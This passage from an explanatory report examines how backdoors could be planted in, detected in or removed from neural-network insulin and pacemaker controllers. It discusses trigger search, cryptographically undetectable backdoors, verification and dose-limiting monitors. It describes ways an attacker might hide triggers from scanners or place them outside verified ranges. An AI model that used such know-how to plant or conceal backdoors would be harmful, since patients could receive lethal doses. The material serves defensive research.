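The Plan2Cleanse paper compares the method with its own run of PolicyCleanse, which it limited to 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse reached about 80% with the humanoid robots after 3,000 episodes in its original tests, so the comparison partly reflects the smaller number of episodes. But Plan2Cleanse also needed far fewer simulated steps per trigger with the humanoid robots, an average of 46 against 765. Like PolicyCleanse, it found no triggers in clean models. The paper acknowledges that the method can miss rare triggers because it can't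 try every sequence.

In the ant game, random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse, so some of these backdoors were easy to set off. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden in a medical device would choose a rarer trigger. The last row of the table is probably a better guide to such an attack than the first, but even that row's trigger was one its designers expected someone could find.

#### Cleansing the policy

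Both methods also try to repair the agent. PolicyCleanse retrains it on the triggers that the prober found, paired with better actions. Plan2Cleanse leaves the model unchanged and monitors for actions close to a known trigger. When it detects one, it simulates several possible responses and picks the best. With triggers present, Plan2Cleanse raised the humanoid robot's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. PolicyCleanse did better with the ant-like robot, with a win rate of 40.3% against 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

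Trying to repair a backdoored model can make it perform worse. *Plan2Cleanse* tested a repair based on Neural Cleanse in the Atari game Breakout. The repair cut the agent's score from 22.9 to 8.2 without the trigger and from 16.3 to 6.5 with it. A developer who tried to remove a backdoor from a dosing network would have to repeat all the ordinary performance tests afterwards.

#### Applying the search to insulin

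A search of this kind could plausibly work on an insulin controller. Instead of an opponent, it would control meals, exercise, gaps in the readings and sensor errors, looking for sequences that drive a simulated patient's glucose dangerously low. Computing power shouldn't be the main obstacle. If each episode were a simulated day, 500 runs of 1,000 episodes would need 500,000 simulated days, about a ninth of what the University of Virginia team generated to train its network.

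The larger problem is that a controller without a backdoor can also fail, as RL4BG did on faulty readings. A search free to forge any readings could make almost any controller give an overdose. A fairer test would give the same sequence of readings to a trusted conventional controller and flag only the cases where the learned one did much worse. The test would also need a simulator that has not been tampered with, since a corrupted one could hide the trigger.

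### Backdoors that no efficient method can find

Better search methods will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor and proves that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can detect either one. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

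One type of backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Without the secret key, a tester who submits inputs has no realistic chance of finding one on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Reading the model doesn't help the tester find such an input either, although it might reveal that the model contains a signature check.

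The other construction hides a backdoor in a simple kind of network in which the first layer's weights are random numbers and only the output layer is trained. The trainer uses the correct data and the correct algorithm, but draws the random numbers from a special distribution that contains a secret pattern. Even an inspector who has the weights, the data and the random numbers can't efficiently distinguish those numbers from ones drawn from the correct distribution.

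| | Signature construction | Random-number construction |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard; for the second kind of network, finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard |
| What the inspector can use | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Weights, training data and random numbers |
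| Weakness for the attacker | The signature check may be visible in the model | Anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger others |
| Still open | Whether the same backdoor can also be hidden from a reader of the weights | Whether the backdoor survives further training |

The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has used an undetectable one. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers, not to controllers that choose a dose. The random-number construction also does not cover training that adjusts every layer, which is how most modern networks are trained.

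The theorem also assumes that inputs and keys can be large, but an insulin controller's input may be too small. Common digital signatures are several hundred bits long. If a glucose reading can take 360 values, an hour of 12 readings holds at most about 102 bits, and realistic sequences hold far fewer, so a signature of normal length would not fit. A few seconds of heart signal can hold more bits, but an attacker would struggle to control every sample. These limits don't rule out a simpler secret pattern that a search is unlikely to find.

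A manufacturer can block the second construction by preventing the trainer from choosing the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly so that no single dishonest party controls them. The customer would also need proof that the trainer used them.

#### A limit on the impossibility result

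Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker influences training only through examples labelled according to *V*, a hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If the model learns to apply *V* to new inputs, then ordinary training can learn *V* from those examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If *V* is too hard to learn, the attack fails because the model cannot learn it either.

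Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When *V* depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When *V* combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both groups of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

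This result is only limited help to a defender, because the defender needs examples of triggers. After an accident, a manufacturer might have one triggered log, or none that it recognises. Kaneko also tried to get examples from the backdoored model with a trigger-reconstruction tool. This worked when the trigger required up to eight text strings to appear together, but usually failed at ten. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, control the random numbers or tailor the training inputs to a secret key, and a supplier of finished models could do any of these.

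### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing backdoors without looking for them to washing germs off hands without seeing them. The defender runs the model on randomly chosen inputs instead of the suspicious one, then uses the results to work out the answer for the suspicious input.

The hypothetical insulin patient shows how this works when the correct answer follows a straight line. With a reading of 210 mg/dL and 1.2 units of active insulin, the right extra dose is 0.8 units. Suppose a backdoor makes the model command 10 units for exactly that input. The defender instead asks about two other inputs on the same line:

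- 230 mg/dL with 1.0 unit active, one step away: the model answers 1.4 units
- 270 mg/dL with 0.6 units active, three steps away: the model answers 2.6 units

The dose rises by 0.6 units per step, so going back one step from 1.4 units gives 0.8 units, the correct dose. In practice, the defender repeats this calculation with many random pairs and takes the median. The attacker can corrupt a few answers, but corrupting most of them would make the model perform noticeably badly at its ordinary task.

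The guarantee requires that the model be accurate on ordinary inputs and that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give methods for functions close to a straight line, a polynomial or certain simple rules on yes-or-no inputs. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of samples, but usually has to assume that the correct answers have the required form. That form depends on the task, so an attacker who supplies only the model can't change it.

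Insulin dosing only partly meets the second condition. The calculation in the example is linear, but a real controller stops insulin when glucose is low and can't give a negative dose. The method for linear functions also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Glucose readings aren't spread this way, and a list of 12 random values would rarely resemble readings a body could produce.

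The basic method's guarantee is also much looser than the model's usual accuracy. If a controller with *n* inputs is usually accurate to within *e* units, the method guarantees a dose only to within 20*n* × *e* units of the right one. Suppose a controller has 15 inputs and is usually accurate to within 0.0317 units, the level at which 99% of AIDANET's small doses matched those of the original algorithm. The guarantee would then be 20 × 15 × 0.0317 = 9.5 units, which is far too loose for a manufacturer to rely on for a dose. Typical errors might be much smaller, and the paper has a better version of the method for cases where the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

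Randomised smoothing looks similar but protects less. It averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, so a small trigger loses its effect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can work if the defender knows how much a trigger can change the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt every input near the original, which makes the average wrong too. Smoothing would also be a poor defence against a trigger such as a real meal followed by exercise, where nobody has altered the readings.

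The best way to remove a suspected backdoor from the small networks in the insulin trials may be to discard the network and train a new one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues mention this option but set it aside because they want a method that takes fewer resources than retraining. Retraining an 11 Kb network that imitates an existing controller should take few resources. As with the corrupted rollout buffer, retraining helps only if the manufacturer also replaces or checks the data, libraries, simulator and random numbers.

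### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is compromised, and that a scanner catches 95% of compromised models but also flags 5% of clean ones. These rates are hypothetical. Of 100,000 models:

- 100 are compromised, and the scanner flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 4,995 of them.
- The scanner flags 5,090 models in total, and 95 ÷ 5,090 is about 2%.

About 98% of the flagged models are therefore clean. This share depends heavily on how common compromised models are. If an intruder in the training system had compromised 1 model in 10, 68% of flags would be correct. A second scanner with the same error rates would also help. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 27% of the models that both flagged would be compromised. In practice, two scanners that look for similar signs will often be wrong about the same models.

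Published tests are too small to show that false alarms are rare enough. Guo and colleagues' scanner flagged none of the 50 clean agents in each game, but a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still have about an 8% chance of the same result in one game. The 95% catch rate is even less certain, because researchers measure it on attacks they know about. An attacker who has the same scanner can keep adjusting the backdoor until the scanner misses it.

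A flag is still a good reason to hold back a release while engineers investigate. They should keep copies of the model, data and training records before changing anything, then repeat the scan with new random starting conditions and a different kind of method. If the scanner produced a candidate trigger, they can try it on simulated patients, and on a second model trained with different software and separately sourced data. If both models respond dangerously, the input is probably an adversarial example rather than a planted trigger, though the manufacturer still has a weakness to fix. If only the flagged model responds dangerously, tampering becomes much more likely.

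Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader form of this comparison, in which several different models run side by side and people review the cases where they disagree. The researchers have not validated the idea or assessed its cost. A pump maker with a conventional controller already has one independent model to compare against, and could release the conventional version while the investigation continues.

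## Can testing or proof rule a backdoor out?

Testing can't rule a backdoor out, because it only shows how a controller behaves on the inputs tried. A proof can rule out a particular harm, such as a large dose while glucose is low, for every input in a stated range, including triggers nobody has thought of. Researchers have proved this kind of statement about small networks that forecast glucose and about image classifiers. There seems to be no published proof for a neural controller that has dosed insulin in people.

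### Simulated trials

Developers usually try a new insulin controller on virtual patients before it reaches real ones. The best-known simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, describe the equations behind it, known as the Dalla Man model. The equations track ten changing quantities in the body, and more than 40 parameters distinguish one virtual patient from another. A simulated trial repeats the same cycle:

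1. The simulator produces a sensor reading from the patient's current state.
2. The controller receives the reading and commands a dose.
3. The simulator moves the equations forward by a few minutes, adding any meal in the test plan.

After simulating days or weeks, the developer calculates how much of that time glucose was in range and how much was spent low. Simulation allows tests that would be unethical on people, such as a huge unannounced meal or a sensor that fails overnight.

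According to Dutta and colleagues, the FDA accepts the model in place of animal trials for testing control algorithms before human studies. It does not replace the human studies. Nazzal and colleagues observe that medical device certification still relies heavily on clinical trials, while other fields commonly use automatic formal tests.

Data from virtual patients leave out much of what real patients experience. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) used Simglucose, a Python version of the simulator, to generate 40 days of data for each of 30 virtual patients. They discarded ten of the patients because their simulated glucose fell below zero, which is physically impossible. Only 0.11% of the remaining readings were low, and the data contained no information on exercise, so a backdoor triggered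 by exercise would have stayed dormant.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a controller completes 3,000 independent patient-days without a dangerous failure. If *p* is the chance of a failure on any one day, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians conventionally ask how large *p* could be before that chance drops below 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

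The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the controller fails on no more than about 1 patient-day in 1,000. Among 100,000 users, that rate would still allow about 100 failures a day. In general, *n* patient-days without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 ÷ *n* on the failure rate per patient-day.

| Clean patient-days | Comparable to | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would allow among 100,000 users |
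|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | The week-long AIDANET pilot with six adults | 7 in 100 | 7,000 a day |
| 3,000 | Eight years of use by one person | 1 in 1,000 | 100 a day |
| 4.5 million | The simulated data behind the University of Virginia network | 1 in 1.5 million | One every 15 days |

The last row shows how much simulation can add, but the calculation holds only if the days are independent. Simulating 30 virtual patients for 100 days each also gives 3,000 patient-days, but from only 30 bodies. If a controller were dangerous for one person in 50, there would be a 55% chance that none of the 30 patients was at risk. Simulating each patient for 1,000 days would not change that chance.

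A deliberate trigger breaks a more basic assumption, that the test days resemble the days on which people will use the device. If the trigger is a forged sequence of readings and the test plan contains no forgeries, the trigger never occurs, whether the trial lasts 3,000 days or 4.5 million. The first time an attacker sends the sequence to a patient's device, the controller may fail with near certainty. The bound of 1 in 1,000 is correct for ordinary days but does not cover days when the device is attacked.

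There are too many possible inputs to test them all. A glucose sensor that reports whole numbers from 40 to 400 mg/dL has 361 possible values, so six readings, or half an hour of data, can form 361⁶ sequences, about 2 × 10¹⁵. Testing them all at a million per second would take around 70 years.

The number of sequences falls sharply if the tester considers only those a body could plausibly produce. If glucose changes by at most 25 mg/dL between readings, six readings give about 1.2 × 10¹¹ sequences, which the same computer could try in 35 hours. Exhaustive testing of the readings is therefore just about conceivable for a very small network that looks back only half an hour. With an hour of readings, testing would take roughly 70 million years, even before the tester varies the insulin history. An attacker who forges readings could also exceed the 25 mg/dL limit, unless the device rejects larger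 jumps.

### Searching for failures

Testers can find failures faster if they use the result of each test to choose the next. Engineers call this falsification, because the search tries to show that a safety rule is false. They first turn the rule into a number. For the rule that glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL, the number could be

margin = lowest glucose in the run − 70

A negative margin means the controller broke the rule. Suppose glucose falls to 95 mg/dL after a simulated dinner, a margin of 25. When the user takes the mealtime bolus 20 minutes earlier, glucose falls to 82, a margin of 12. The search would then try a still earlier bolus or a smaller dinner, and continue until the margin turns negative or time runs out. If it finds a violation, the engineer has a specific sequence of events to replay and investigate.

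*In-Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, by Sankaranarayanan, Bortz and colleagues, describes a project that uses one such tool, S-TaLiRo, to simulate millions of patterns of meals and boluses. These simulations cover far more situations than a clinical trial could, but still only a small sample of those possible.

The search needs a rule that a controller without a backdoor could meet. In a review of artificial pancreas systems, Kushner (2019) warns against requiring that hypoglycaemia never occur, because no current algorithm could meet that requirement. Exercise or a sensor error can send glucose too low before the controller can react, and the controller can't remove insulin already delivered. Kushner suggests attaching conditions to such a rule, such as limits on the size and timing of meals. Another option is to restrict the controller's own commands.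 In one of the review's examples, whenever glucose is at or below 70 mg/dL, the pump must deliver no insulin until glucose has stayed above 70 for ten minutes. This kind of rule suits a search for backdoors because unusual meals or exercise can't force the controller to break it.

Falsification works best when near misses guide the search towards a failure, and a well-made backdoor may produce none. The margin could stay around 25 for every sequence except the trigger, where it drops to −30. The search would then do little better than guessing, because the margins of harmless sequences would not show which were closer to the trigger. BADControl's weakness was more gradual, yet the falsification tool that its designers tried found only one crash in 60 runs. Many backdoors in neural networks also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, which helps guide a search. Even so, a search that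 finds no failure does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

### How a proof can cover an unknown trigger

A proof about a network covers a range of inputs instead of a list. The verifier, a program that looks for the proof, works out which outputs the range could produce. If the worst of these is acceptable, the output is acceptable for every input in the range, including any an attacker may have chosen.

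The simplest method, interval bounds, can be worked by hand. Take the hypothetical patient with a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. Let *x* be the insulin needed to bring glucose down to target, so that *x* = (glucose − 110) ÷ 50, and let *y* be the insulin on board. An invented network computes the extra dose with two artificial neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*)

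*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 2)

dose = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The first neuron computes the ordinary correction. The second stops the dose from growing once glucose passes 210 mg/dL, so the network never gives more than 2 units. A verifier doesn't know that in advance. Suppose it has to consider every glucose level from 110 to 310 mg/dL, which makes *x* range from 0 to 4, and every amount of insulin on board from 0 to 1 unit:

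- *x* − *y* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 4 − 0 = 4, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 4.
- *x* − 2 lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2.
- The dose therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 4 − 0 = 4 units.

This proves that the network never gives more than 4 units on these inputs. The bound is correct but loose, since the real maximum is 2. It is loose because the calculation combines the largest *h*₁, which requires glucose of 310, with the smallest *h*₂, which requires glucose of 210 or less, and glucose can't be at both levels at once.

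Splitting the range gives a tighter limit. The same steps give a maximum of 2 units for glucose from 110 to 210, and 3 units for both 210 to 260 and 260 to 310. The verifier has therefore proved a limit of 3 units for the whole range, and thinner slices would bring the limit closer to 2.

Now suppose someone has added a hidden third neuron, *h*₃ = max(0, 100*y* − 99), and changed the output to *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 8*h*₃. The new neuron outputs zero unless more than 0.99 units are on board, and at 1 unit it adds 8 units to the dose. A tester who tried 100 random values of *y* would have a 37% chance of missing it. The verifier can't miss it, because *h*₃ lies between 0 and 1 over the full range of *y*, which raises the upper bound from 3 to 11 units, and the proof of a 3-unit limit fails. If the verifier then splits the range of *y* at 0.99, it can prove the limit below that point, and the engineer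 can examine the narrow band above it.

A sound verifier may fail to approve a safe network because its bounds are too loose, so a failed proof is not evidence of a backdoor. But it won't approve a network that breaks the rule.

#### Exact methods and their cost

A verifier can avoid loose bounds by treating each neuron of this kind as a switch that is off when its input is negative and on otherwise. With every switch fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and standard optimisation software can find the largest possible dose. Dutta and colleagues encode their glucose networks this way, as a mixed-integer linear program.

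Proof is difficult because the number of possible combinations of neuron states doubles with each added neuron. Two neurons have 4 combinations, 16 have 65,536, and 192 have about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Good solvers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the time needed is hard to predict and can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

The cryptographic backdoors described by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues further limit what proof can achieve. A sound verifier would have to reject a network whose backdoor broke the rule. If it could also approve the corresponding clean networks quickly, it could efficiently tell the two apart, which they proved to be impossible. For the kinds of network that their theorem covers, any sound verifier must therefore be slow or approve almost none of the clean ones. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by choosing a network that it can verify,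 and treating a failed proof as a reason not to release it.

### Proofs about glucose forecasts

The published proofs closest to insulin dosing concern networks that forecast glucose. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, asked whether such a network always predicts lower glucose when the patient receives more insulin and nothing else changes. Their networks, trained on data from people with type 1 diabetes, forecast glucose an hour ahead from half an hour of glucose readings and insulin doses, seven of each.

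To check the rule, they gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one insulin entry was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A solver then looked for the largest amount by which the second forecast could exceed the first. If that amount was zero or less, extra insulin could not raise the forecast within the ranges checked. The check covered glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL, with changes of up to 25 between readings. The insulin entry under test could go up to 5 units, and the others up to 0.1.

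| Network | Forecast error | Does extra insulin never raise the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary layers of eight neurons | 46 mg/dL | No |
| First layer handles glucose and insulin separately | 47 mg/dL | No |
| Same separation, plus restrictions on the signs of the weights | 46 mg/dL | Yes, proved |

The violations were large. In one case, a glucose sequence from a patient's records ended at 43 mg/dL. With that sequence as input, raising a single insulin entry from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the second network's forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller that used this forecast might respond to dangerously low glucose by delivering more insulin.

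Nobody had tampered with these networks. Kushner and colleagues suggest that the networks learned a misleading correlation, because people take large insulin doses just before meals and their glucose then rises. The researchers had tried to exclude periods affected by meals, but meal records are often unreliable. The networks that broke the rule were about as accurate as the one that obeyed it, so an accuracy test would not have told them apart, but a proof did. An accuracy test would miss a backdoor for the same reason.

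The third network obeys the rule because of how the researchers built it. In its first layer, every weight on an insulin input is zero or negative, so more insulin can only lower the neurons' values or leave them unchanged. Every later weight on the path to the forecast is zero or positive, so more insulin can never raise the forecast. A reviewer can confirm this without a solver by checking the signs of the weights, and the guarantee holds for all inputs. It would still hold if the training set were poisoned, as long as the finished weights had the right signs.

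The weight restriction would not stop every backdoor in the forecaster, because it did not cover the weights on the glucose inputs. A particular pattern of readings could still produce a forecast of 300 mg/dL for someone whose glucose is 80 mg/dL. A predictive controller could then dose for high glucose that wasn't coming.

A developer might extend the idea to a network that chooses doses. The signs of the weights could ensure that the dose never falls as the latest reading rises, and never rises as earlier readings or insulin on board rise. The largest dose in any range of inputs would then occur where the latest reading is highest and the other inputs are lowest. Calculating the dose at that point would prove an upper limit for the whole range. This is an inference from the mathematics, and such a network might control glucose less well than an unrestricted one.

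#### Bigger networks and narrower rules

Bagheri and colleagues checked a longer list of rules on a network that forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. It had two layers of eight neurons and six outputs. Its average error was 3.03 mg/dL, well within their limit of 12, but it broke every rule when inputs could vary over the full range in their data. They then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the rules held.

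One rule allowed successive glucose values to differ by no more than 20 mg/dL when past readings were between 109 and 180 mg/dL. The small network passed. A larger one, with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers, also passed, but the proof took 16 days. Another rule required a forecast below 220 mg/dL after a dose of 5 units when readings were between 212 and 222 mg/dL. Only the small network satisfied that rule, while only the larger one satisfied some others. A proof therefore applies to one set of weights, so the manufacturer has to repeat it after every retraining.

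Narrow ranges are a serious weakness against an attacker. A proof for readings between 109 and 180 does not cover a sequence that includes a reading of 105, so an attacker who knew the range could place the trigger just outside it. The manufacturer could close that gap by making the device switch to a conventional controller whenever an input leaves the verified range, but with a range this narrow, the device would switch often.

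Size may be less of an obstacle for the networks in insulin trials. If AIDANET's 11 Kb means 11 kilobytes and each weight takes four bytes, the network has at most about 2,800 weights, roughly a fifth as many as the larger network that Bagheri and colleagues verified. But their tools handled only networks without internal memory. In 2022 they knew of no verifier that could check a broad set of rules on recurrent networks, which have such memory and are commonly used for data that arrive in sequence.

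### Verifying the absence of a trigger

A rule about doses catches a backdoor only if the backdoor breaks that rule. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, tried to rule out the trigger itself. They worked with classifiers of handwritten digits and asked whether any 3 × 3 patch, placed at the same position on every image, could make the network report a digit of the attacker's choice. Their method has five steps:

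1. Draw a small set of images at random.
2. Choose a position for the patch, and let its nine pixels take any value while the rest of each image stays fixed.
3. Calculate bounds through the network to find what the patch would have to look like to change each image's label.
4. Check whether one patch could meet those conditions for every image in the set. If not, no trigger at that position works on the whole set.
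5. Repeat for every position, then for new random sets.

The last step combines many small proofs into a statistical conclusion. If a trigger works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at most 41% of sets can be free of a trigger that works on all five. If the verifier proves that clearly more than 41% of the sampled sets are free of one, a trigger with a 90% success rate probably doesn't exist. For a network with three layers of ten neurons, reaching that conclusion took 95 sets for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

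At this setting, Pham and Sun cleared three of the six networks they tested for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. Checking one digit took an average of half an hour on the smallest of these networks and about eight hours on the largest. Many runs on the other networks reached the time limit.

In a separate experiment, they cleared 455 of 510 combinations of network and digit, including networks with 1,024 neurons in a layer. This guarantee is weaker, though. It rules out only a patch that works on every image in a fixed set of up to 100, so a patch that works on all but one could still exist.

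When the method can't rule out a backdoor in a network, it tries to construct a trigger. Pham and Sun planted backdoors in 45 networks, and the method recovered the trigger in all 33 where the attack had worked well enough to test. In an unpoisoned network, it also found patches that worked at least 80% of the time for two digits. These patches were adversarial inputs, so finding a working trigger does not prove tampering.

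An unreliable trigger is much harder to rule out. A trigger that works 30% of the time would work on all five images in a set only 0.24% of the time, so the verifier would have to show that more than 99.76% of sets are safe.

A version for insulin might test whether any single set of values for three consecutive readings would lead to a large dose in most low-glucose histories, with the rest of each patient's recorded history unchanged. Nobody appears to have tried this on a dosing network. The analyst also needs to know the form of the trigger in advance. Pham and Sun exclude most triggers that change with the input, so their guarantee would not cover an unannounced meal, which affects many readings by different amounts in different people.

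### From a single dose to a whole night

A dose that is safe once can be dangerous when repeated. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller never commands more than 0.25 units in five minutes. Each such dose lowers the hypothetical patient's glucose by 12.5 mg/dL. A backdoor could stay within the proven limit and still issue the maximum dose 24 times in a row, giving the patient 6 units in two hours, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL.

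One answer is to limit the total insulin as well as each dose. Dutta and colleagues designed a controller that chooses doses using three neural networks, which forecast the likely glucose level, a high estimate and a low estimate. The controller must keep each dose and the total over several hours within fixed limits, whatever the networks forecast. It must also keep the low estimate from falling too far, but that protection depends on the accuracy of the network that produces the estimate. If the forecasts make the requirements impossible to meet, the controller relaxes some of them, and as a last resort returns to the patient's basal rate or stops the insulin.

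The researchers tested this design in simulation and did not prove that it keeps patients safe. In runs based on clinical data, hypoglycaemia occurred in an average of 2.7 out of 100 trials per patient. The simulated patient in those runs was another neural network, trained on the same data as the forecaster. That could make the controller look better than it is, although Dutta and colleagues argue that the simulated patient could also add errors.

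A proof about glucose over time has to model the patient's body. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan did this in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (2017) for a simple hand-written controller that switches between preset insulin rates as glucose moves from one range to another. They modeled the body with the Dalla Man equations and used a tool that follows ranges of possible states forward in time. Nazzal and colleagues list the properties checked as glucose not going too low, not going too high, and staying in the normal range.

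Loose bounds get looser when a verifier follows ranges over time. If each five-minute step added only 2 mg/dL of uncertainty in either direction, the range would widen by 48 mg/dL each way over two hours. For a patient predicted to stay at 110, the range would then run from 62 to 158, and the verifier could not rule out hypoglycaemia even if it never occurs. Replacing the handful of preset rates with a neural network would add that network's own loose bounds at every step.

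Few researchers have applied formal methods to security in these systems. Nazzal and colleagues searched a research database for work on artificial pancreas security and found 20 papers, one of which used formal methods for validation. That paper modelled two hand-written controllers and an attacker who intercepts messages to the pump. Its tool uses many simulated runs to estimate the probability of harm, so it shares some of the limits of ordinary testing.

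### Pacemaker timing

Pacemakers suit formal proof better than insulin pumps do, because timers control much of their behaviour. An engineer can represent the device as a timed automaton, which is a diagram of states with clocks that control when the device moves between them. A program called a model checker explores every possible order and timing of heartbeats. It can cover infinitely many possible times because it groups those that lead to the same behaviour. Jiang, Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues have applied this approach to pacemakers.

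For the simple pacemaker with a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute, two useful rules would be:

- No more than one second passes without a detected beat or a pulse.
- Two pulses are never less than half a second apart.

Neither rule mentions a learned model. If a backdoored classifier decided which signals counted as beats, the second rule would still hold, provided the verified timer enforced it. The timer would not send pulses too close together whatever the classifier reported, so the attacker could not make the device pace dangerously fast.

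The first rule would also hold, but it would no longer protect the patient. If the classifier reported a false beat every 0.9 seconds, the timer would keep restarting and never send a pulse. The heart could stop while the device still met its specification. To rule this out, the engineer would have to state the rule in terms of real beats and then prove that the classifier never reports a beat that didn't happen. That is a claim about electrical signals from a living heart, and it is far harder to write down, let alone prove.

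### The patient, the rule and the code

A proof that covers the patient's body as well as the controller depends on the equations used to model the body. Dutta and colleagues note that some parameters in the Dalla Man model may change over time, and that measuring some of its internal quantities directly would require intrusive studies with radioactive tracers. A verifier can allow for this uncertainty by giving each parameter a range, but ranges narrow enough to give tight bounds may exclude the actual patient. A proof about only the controller's commands doesn't need these equations, but it establishes less about what will happen to the patient.

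Someone also has to choose the rule. A limit of 3 units may be too high for a small child and too low for an adult who needs a lot of insulin. Bagheri and colleagues argue that developers should state the requirements for a particular patient or population and consult physicians about the thresholds. A backdoor that gave a patient too little insulin would pass any proof that only limited the maximum dose, so the developer would need a separate rule for high glucose.

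The verified network may also differ from the one in the device. A verifier usually treats weights as exact numbers, whereas a small processor rounds them. Other software fills gaps in the readings and rescales them before they reach the network. A proof that covers inputs between 0 and 1 does not apply if faulty rescaling produces 1.3. The manufacturer should therefore verify the network with the rounded weights, check the surrounding code, and confirm that the file on the device is the one it verified. Developers can verify ordinary code too, as they did for part of the GlucOS insulin system.

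If a manufacturer can state a dose limit precisely enough to prove, it can often enforce that limit with a few lines of code placed after the network. This usually takes less work than a 16-day proof, and it doesn't need repeating each time the network changes. Proof is more valuable for rules that a simple cap can't enforce, such as the rule that extra insulin must never raise the glucose forecast.

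## Can an independent limit protect the patient from a compromised controller?

An independent limit can turn a potentially fatal insulin overdose into a smaller one, even if nobody knows that the controller has a backdoor. The most complete published example is GlucOS, which kept virtual patients' glucose in range most of the time while a malicious controller tried to give ten times the right dose. Such a limit protects less well against false sensor readings and harm that builds up slowly. A pacemaker that wrongly withholds pulses needs a different kind of protection.

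### A simple component has the last word

With an independent limit, a complex controller proposes each dose and a much simpler component, which security engineers call a reference monitor, decides how much of it the pump delivers. The monitor works without information about the controller's weights or the backdoor's trigger. In a related design, the Simplex architecture, a simple backup controller takes over when the complex one moves the system towards an unsafe state.

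A fixed maximum dose is the simplest limit, but three units might be right before dinner and dangerous at 3 am. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore set the limit relative to a second, trusted controller. The untrusted controller can be any model, and theirs was a neural network that anticipates meals. The trusted one, which they call the reactive model, is a PID controller that uses only measured glucose and insulin already given. It can't dose for a meal until glucose starts to rise, so it controls glucose less well, but a user can check its calculation by hand.

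GlucOS is based on the assumption that any two correct controllers deliver about the same total insulin over a long enough period, because food and the body's background needs determine the total. A predictive controller mainly gives some of it sooner. GlucOS therefore treats the network's extra insulin as insulin given early, and limits the amount given early to three hours' worth of basal insulin.

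### The three-hour account

The calculation runs every five minutes:

1. Both controllers receive the recent readings and doses, and each proposes a pump rate for the next 30 minutes.
2. GlucOS adds up how much more insulin the network has given over the past three hours than the reactive model would have.
3. If the new proposal keeps this excess within the allowance, the pump follows the network.
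4. If it doesn't, GlucOS reduces the proposal until it fits.

When the network wants more insulin than the reactive model,

dose = reactive dose + the smaller of (network dose − reactive dose) and (allowance − excess so far).

A matching lower limit applies when the network wants less.

Take a new hypothetical patient who needs 1 unit of basal insulin an hour, has a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and is asleep at a target of 110 mg/dL. The allowance is 3 units. A trigger makes the network ask for 10 units an hour. If each five-minute dose counts separately, the first comparison is:

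- Network: 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 units
- Reactive model: 1 ÷ 12 = 0.08 units
- Excess: 0.75 units

Four such doses use up the allowance, so after 20 minutes the pump delivers only the dose the reactive model calculates. That dose soon falls to zero because the calculation accounts for the extra insulin on board. Over an hour of the attack, the cap reduces the excess insulin from 9 units to 3, enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL instead of 450 mg/dL.

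### When three early units are safe

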